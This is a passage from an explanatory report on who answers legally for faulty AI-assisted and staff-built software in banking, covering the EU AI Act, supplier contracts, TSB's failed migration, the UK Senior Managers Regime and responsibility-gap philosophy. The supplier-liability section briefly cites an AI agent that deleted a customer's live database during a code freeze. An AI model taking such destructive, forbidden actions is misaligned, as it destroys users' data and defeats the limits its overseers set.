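The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. Providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation and manage quality, among other duties. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other uses on the same list. The amendments also simplify some requirements for companies with fewer than 750 employees, if their turnover or balance sheet is small enough.

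Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties until somebody substantially modifies them. The exemption suits a commercial product that changes once a year better than a tool that staff rewrite every week. An employee who asks an assistant to add a new data source to a bank's credit score might end the exemption without knowing it existed. The bank would need someone to decide whether each change was substantial.

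### Whether suppliers should bear more of the cost

Neither the directive nor the AI Act would make a supplier pay for the bank's $2 million loss. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In an interview with Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system. By late October, EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring liability rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

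There is a good economic case for making suppliers pay more for failures. Replit could protect all its customers by separating test and live databases, while each customer would have had to discover the danger alone. Suppliers also choose the settings that have left many AI-built apps open to strangers. They sell assistants to people who can't read code, yet their terms make those people responsible for checking it. A supplier that owes at most a year's fees has less reason to prevent a rare but expensive failure, though it still risks losing customers.

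Suppliers could spread the cost of losses from faulty generated code across their customers. If one business customer in 10,000 lost $2 million each year this way, covering every loss would cost an average of $200 per customer per year. The loss rate and amount are invented, and nobody has published a reliable failure rate, which insurers would need before they could set a price.

The main objection to making the supplier liable for these tools is that only the firm knows how it will use them. Replit tells customers that "you're the only one who knows what 'fixed' means in your context". A phone charger has one use, but the same few lines of code could sort money-laundering alerts or lunch orders. A supplier liable for both would have to either charge customers with low-risk uses for the bank's risk or ask every customer what they were building. Full liability for the supplier would also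 give the bank less reason to test its tools, even though the bank is better placed to notice errors in its interest payments.

This objection is strong for the blank-country fault. Treating an empty field as zero is often correct, and a supplier can't know that in this case it hides a money launderer. The objection is much weaker for the deletion of Lemkin's database. A supplier doesn't need to understand a customer's business to know that an agent shouldn't delete live data during a freeze, or that an app that checks who its visitors are shouldn't then let all of them read its records. Suppliers could reasonably accept more liability for behavior that is wrong in almost any setting, and leave customers responsible for rules that depend on the customer's own work.

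The division of responsibility between supplier and firm would shift as assistants improved. An assistant doesn't have the context to interpret a blank country field as a bank would, but it can detect that the request doesn't cover blanks and ask how to handle them. If the analyst answered that blanks should go at the top and the script still put them at the bottom, the supplier could no longer claim that it lacked context. A careless answer from the analyst, however, would leave a record that supported the supplier.

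The standard contracts make no such distinction. Anthropic's and Replit's liability caps apply to both a deleted database and a misunderstood request, and the older OpenAI agreement makes an exception only if the supplier was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. A bank still has to answer to its supervisor for the tool, whatever it recovers from the supplier.

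## What the firm and its senior managers answer for

After a computer migration failed at the British bank TSB in 2018, regulators fined both the bank and the executive in charge of its technology. A supplier built the system, which was much larger than anything an office worker makes with an AI assistant. The case is still useful because the regulators set out in detail what they expect of an executive who relies on software someone else made.

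### The failed migration at TSB

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. Two Sabadell subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, were to design, build and run the platform with the help of 85 other suppliers.

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018 and had no practical way to reverse the move. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and lasted until December. TSB paid them £32.7 million in redress, according to the regulators' joint news release. In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. Both fines included a 30% discount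 for settling.

One of the failings was TSB's decision, in the last few weeks before the migration, to accept a proposal from SABIS to test only one of the platform's two data centres. The centres ran at the same time so that services would continue if one failed, and TSB had planned to test them together. The PRA found that staff took the decision to test only one informally and did not document or escalate it, because the IT department did not see it as a risk. After the migration, errors in how the two centres worked together cut customers off from the app and the website. Testing both centres together might have revealed some of these errors.

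TSB had a board, several committees, an internal audit team and consultants who wrote more than 40 reports on the project. None of this helped with a decision that nobody escalated. Much the same happened with the analyst's script, which went onto the team's shared drive without anyone escalating the decision.

### The steps that Carlos Abarca did not take

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for its relationship with SABIS. He had run the supplier's Spanish arm before he joined TSB. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised SABIS properly.

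TSB had moved a few services to the new platform first, including the mobile app and cash machines, and these had problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery had been too slow. The PRA held that Abarca should then have had TSB formally reassess whether SABIS could deliver everything else.

Abarca also accepted weak evidence that SABIS was ready. On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked its four most important suppliers to confirm their readiness. Three replied within a day, and on 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about the migration. Some tests were still unfinished, and all but one of the suppliers' confirmations came with caveats. The PRA described these documents as, to some extent, "statements of good intention or expectation" rather than statements of fact. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter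 when the tests ended on 17 April, or check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' answers.

Finally, Abarca passed the assurance on to the board, which made its decision on 18 April with the help of a 972-page memorandum. In one paragraph on SABIS, he wrote, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board papers did not include the letter, so the directors could not see how tentative it was.

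The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of £777,357, then reduced it by 30% because he settled. The suppliers' contracts met the PRA's rules on outsourcing, but he received no credit for them because a firm must also supervise the work. "Individuals performing SMFs cannot outsource their responsibilities," the PRA wrote, referring to senior management functions, which are among the jobs that the British rules cover.

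This case differs greatly from that of the alert-ranking script. Everyone at TSB knew about the migration, and Abarca's job description put him in charge of it. The script has no project plan, contracted supplier or launch date. But the PRA's view of evidence still applies. When an AI assistant reports that a script is finished and working, the builder has evidence similar to the letter from SABIS. An executive who hears from the builder that the script works has evidence similar to Abarca's paragraph.

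### How the Senior Managers Regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to British banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm also keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If something goes wrong, the regulators can look up which senior manager was responsible for that area.

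A senior manager isn't automatically guilty when the firm breaks a rule in their area. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against the manager if they show either that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the firm's breach, or that the manager broke a personal conduct rule. One such rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The PRA used that rule against Abarca, whose conduct it placed "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. Under that standard, a manager can make an honest mistake, or a choice that other executives would not have made, without breaking the rule.

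The regime has no senior manager role specifically for AI. Addleshaw Goddard's *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* reports that AI falls broadly under the chief operations function, which normally covers technology, and the chief risk function. But Addleshaw Goddard thinks the head of a business area is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to either function.

Suppose the analyst's bank were British. The script could then concern at least three executives.

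| Senior manager | Why the script falls in their area | Reasonable steps before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Money laundering reporting officer | It decides which alerts the team investigates | Ask teams what software orders their work; have someone investigate a sample of low-ranked alerts |
| Chief operations officer | It reads a live database under an employee's login | Look for automated queries; give staff a quick way to register a tool and get it reviewed |
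| Chief risk officer | It is a risk that the bank hasn't recorded | Make sure the bank's controls cover tools that don't count as models |

The money laundering reporting officer is the most natural person to answer for this failure because the harm was a late report to the authorities, whatever the technical cause. The officer doesn't need to read code to ask why some alerts have waited for months. That is an ordinary management question, and the answer would have led the officer to the script.

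An executive in charge of dozens of teams can't inspect every tool personally. Delegation is normal, and TSB's responsibilities map allowed for it while keeping executives accountable for the result. For small tools, reasonable steps would mostly mean setting up a process to find them, giving it enough staff and checking from time to time that it is working. If a bank with 2,000 office staff has only three tools on its register, the executive should suspect that the register is incomplete.

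### Whether not knowing is a defence

An executive who had never heard of the script could argue that they couldn't have taken steps to control it. This argument has some force because the standard is what was reasonable. Abarca's case doesn't settle it, because he knew about the unfinished tests and relied on the letter anyway.

The better question is why the executive didn't know. The table lists the likely answers for four versions of the story. These answers are an interpretation, because the British regulators have published no case about a tool that staff built with an AI assistant.

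| What the executive did | Strength of the defence |
|---|---|
| Asked teams about their tools and had the database logs checked, but the analyst concealed the script | Strong |
| Had the script tested and low-ranked alerts sampled, but the fault slipped through | Fairly strong, even if the bank itself broke a rule |
| Banned unapproved tools and never checked whether staff obeyed | Weak, because a ban is also only a statement of intention |
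| Heard colleagues mention "the morning list" and asked nothing | Very weak |

Addleshaw Goddard discusses a harder version of the second case. A senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts waiting times from a month to two days and gives 95% of customers the same result as before, but it fails badly for the other 5%. The lawyers see strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but call the matter arguable. Those arguments depend on the manager having weighed the risk, so an executive who never looked into the risk would find them harder to use.

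If executives could be blamed for tools they approved but not for tools they did not know about, they would do best not to ask. The regime removes most of the advantage of not asking when ignorance can itself be the failing. Executives also find it harder to claim surprise as the practice spreads, since one who reads the trade press in 2026 knows that staff at other firms are building software.

A related question is whether a senior manager answers for the conduct of the people in between, such as the analyst's manager, who liked the morning list and never asked who had checked it. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a law firm's note on Abarca's case, points out that the PRA criticised what he did himself. It leaves open whether a senior manager could be liable for misconduct by people further down. Few cases have been published, but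 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022.

The bank can't easily plead ignorance at all, because its own employees built the script and used it every day.

### What Parliament and the regulators said in 2026

In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee concluded in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough about the risks of AI. They also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the MPs heard evidence of executives struggling to assess opaque tools, and that worries about personal liability might be holding back the use of AI.

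The replies appeared in April in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all denied that they had chosen to "wait and see", according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They said existing rules already apply to AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how the Senior Managers Regime covers AI. The regulators had told the committee that they saw no need for a separate senior manager for AI.

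Their argument on that last point is good, at least for staff-built tools. An executive responsible for AI could reasonably say that the fixed-points script, which contains no AI, was someone else's responsibility, whereas responsibility for money-laundering alerts doesn't depend on what the software contains.

In July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance, as Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reported. In October it issued FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and its testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the collection as help with applying the existing rules. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it did little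 to clarify what the FCA expects.

On 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out the regulator's expectations for agentic AI. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The FCA has therefore been consistent about who is accountable. But if Rundle is right, an executive still can't tell from the FCA's findings how much checking would be enough, which is what the MPs had asked.

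### The American approach

The United States has no general equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime. A bank's directors and officers have duties, and regulators can fine or ban individuals, but regulators don't start with a list of which executive is responsible for each area. In practice, the firm usually answers for a failure, as JPMorgan did for its trading loss.

One of the exceptions is close to the analyst's case. In March 2020 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering law, fined Michael LaFontaine $450,000. He had been chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, which had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software produced because it had too few people to investigate them. The bureau found that colleagues had warned him about the cap.

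The cap and the script both left suspicious customers unexamined. But the cap was a policy that managers knew about, and the warnings made it possible to hold one of them responsible. The authorities would have much less evidence against an American executive who had received no warning about the script. In Britain, regulators can start from the written statement of a manager's responsibilities even when nobody warned that manager.

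The American approach has advantages too. A large penalty on the bank affects its shareholders and directors, who can change the compliance budget, and it doesn't depend on finding one culprit among many people who each contributed a little. Abarca's fine is small by comparison. At the same 15%, an executive who earned £250,000 would pay £37,500, or £26,250 after the settlement discount. Damage to their careers may well deter executives more than the fine.

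### What the builder can lose

The law generally makes an employer pay when an employee carelessly harms an outsider in the course of their work. This is usually true even if the employee broke an internal rule, so a bank could not avoid compensating a customer by showing that it had banned the tool. If a staff-built program miscalculated a customer's interest, the bank would owe the correct amount under its contract with the customer anyway.

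The script is different because the people it harmed may not be the bank's customers. Someone whose stolen savings passed through the launderer's account might struggle to show that the bank owed them any duty. A penalty from the supervisor, rather than private claims, would then be the main way to make the bank pay.

In theory, a British employer can recover its loss from a careless employee. The House of Lords allowed this in 1957 in *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage*, a case about a lorry driver. Employers rarely try it because few employees could pay and it could harm relations with the rest of the staff.

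Discipline is more likely. Whether it is fair depends on what the analyst knew and what the bank tolerated. An analyst who ignored clear training and hid the script has done something wrong. It is harder to blame one who showed it to a manager and heard only praise, particularly if the manager keeps their job. FCA conduct rules also require most staff at a British bank to act with due skill, care and diligence, so the regulator could in principle take action against the analyst personally.

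Dismissing the analyst on the first day can also hinder the investigation, because the analyst may be the only person who remembers what they asked the assistant for and which copies of the script exist. Without their help, the bank may never work out which alerts the script hid. It would do better to secure the files and the conversations with the assistant first, and decide on discipline after the analyst has helped to explain them.

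Only some builders need a professional licence. A doctor who relies on a home-made calculator is still responsible for the treatment, and a licensing body can restrict or end their right to practise. Many financial advisers also need a registration that they can lose. A money-laundering analyst usually has no licence, although a script they build could do as much harm as the doctor's calculator. Licensing bodies also judge people mainly on the standards of their own profession, so they can assess whether a doctor should have trusted the calculator but can offer less guidance on how a doctor should build one.

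### A chatbot that could not answer for itself

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for wrong information from its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The reply was that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

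Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that another page gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which to believe.

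Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a statement to a customer, whereas the script only ranked work inside a bank. But the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a tool made by a firm's own employee, because the firm would have an even weaker argument that the tool was separate from it.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any to decide who should pay. Moffatt got his money, but nobody outside the airline learned why the chatbot's answer was wrong or how many other grieving customers had received it.

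### Whether a gap remains once someone is liable

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm from computers. All four are present in the analyst's case.

Nissenbaum's first barrier is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible for the result. The analyst made the request, the assistant wrote the code, a colleague moved the car dealers and a manager welcomed the list. The second is treating bugs as inevitable, so that a harmful one looks like bad luck. The third is using the computer as a scapegoat, as when a team explains that "the system" put an alert last. The fourth is ownership without liability, in which software companies keep the rights to their products but disclaim responsibility for the consequences in their contracts. The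 standard terms of AI assistants continue this practice.

Nissenbaum did not think these barriers made anybody blameless. She wanted clearer standards of care for software and stricter liability for its producers. She also warned against confusing liability with accountability. Liability is meant to compensate the victim, so it can fall on whoever has the money, while accountability requires people to answer for what they did.

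Andreas Matthias made the more radical claim in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of what a machine does. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A machine that learns as it operates can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, and he thought it would be unjust to blame either of them for that behaviour.

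Matthias was writing about machines that learn, and a script that adds up points doesn't learn. The assistant that wrote the script is a product of machine learning, and the analyst could not have predicted its choice. But the analyst could have tested the finished script on an alert with no country, and people are commonly held responsible for ignorance they could have avoided. The version that sends every alert to a language model is closer to what Matthias described, but even then the bank chose to rely on it.

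Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding people responsible involves a flexible set of practices, including blaming someone's character, demanding reasons and imposing sanctions. People can also accept responsibility for putting matters right. Where one of these doesn't suit a case, another may. On this view, Matthias finds a gap because he looks for a single person who meets every condition for blame.

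Tigard is persuasive that accountability is possible here. The bank can be fined, the money laundering reporting officer can be questioned, and the analyst can be asked to help with repairs, although none of them intended any harm. The Senior Managers Regime puts a similar idea into law by making someone responsible in advance, without requiring proof that this person could have predicted the fault.

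But the practices have to work together, and Tigard's argument doesn't guarantee that they will in a particular firm. The regulator might fine the officer, who had never seen the script. The officer can explain why the bank had no register of tools, but not why the script put one customer's alerts at the bottom. If nobody kept the March version, nobody else can explain that either. The accountability gap then remains despite the fine, because the bank can't find the other customers whom the script treated the same way.

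TSB's failure was better documented. The PRA could establish when SABIS wrote its letter, which tests were unfinished and what the board saw, so it could tell other banks what to do differently. It had less evidence about the decision to test one data centre, because nobody had written that decision down.

Preventing a failure takes authority as well as knowledge. Abarca had 13 days between receiving the letter on 5 April and the board's decision on 18 April to ask for better evidence or advise the board to wait, and the fine came five years later. The comparable chance with the alert-ranking script came on the day the analyst copied it to the shared drive, when someone with the authority to hold it back could have asked for one test with an empty field.
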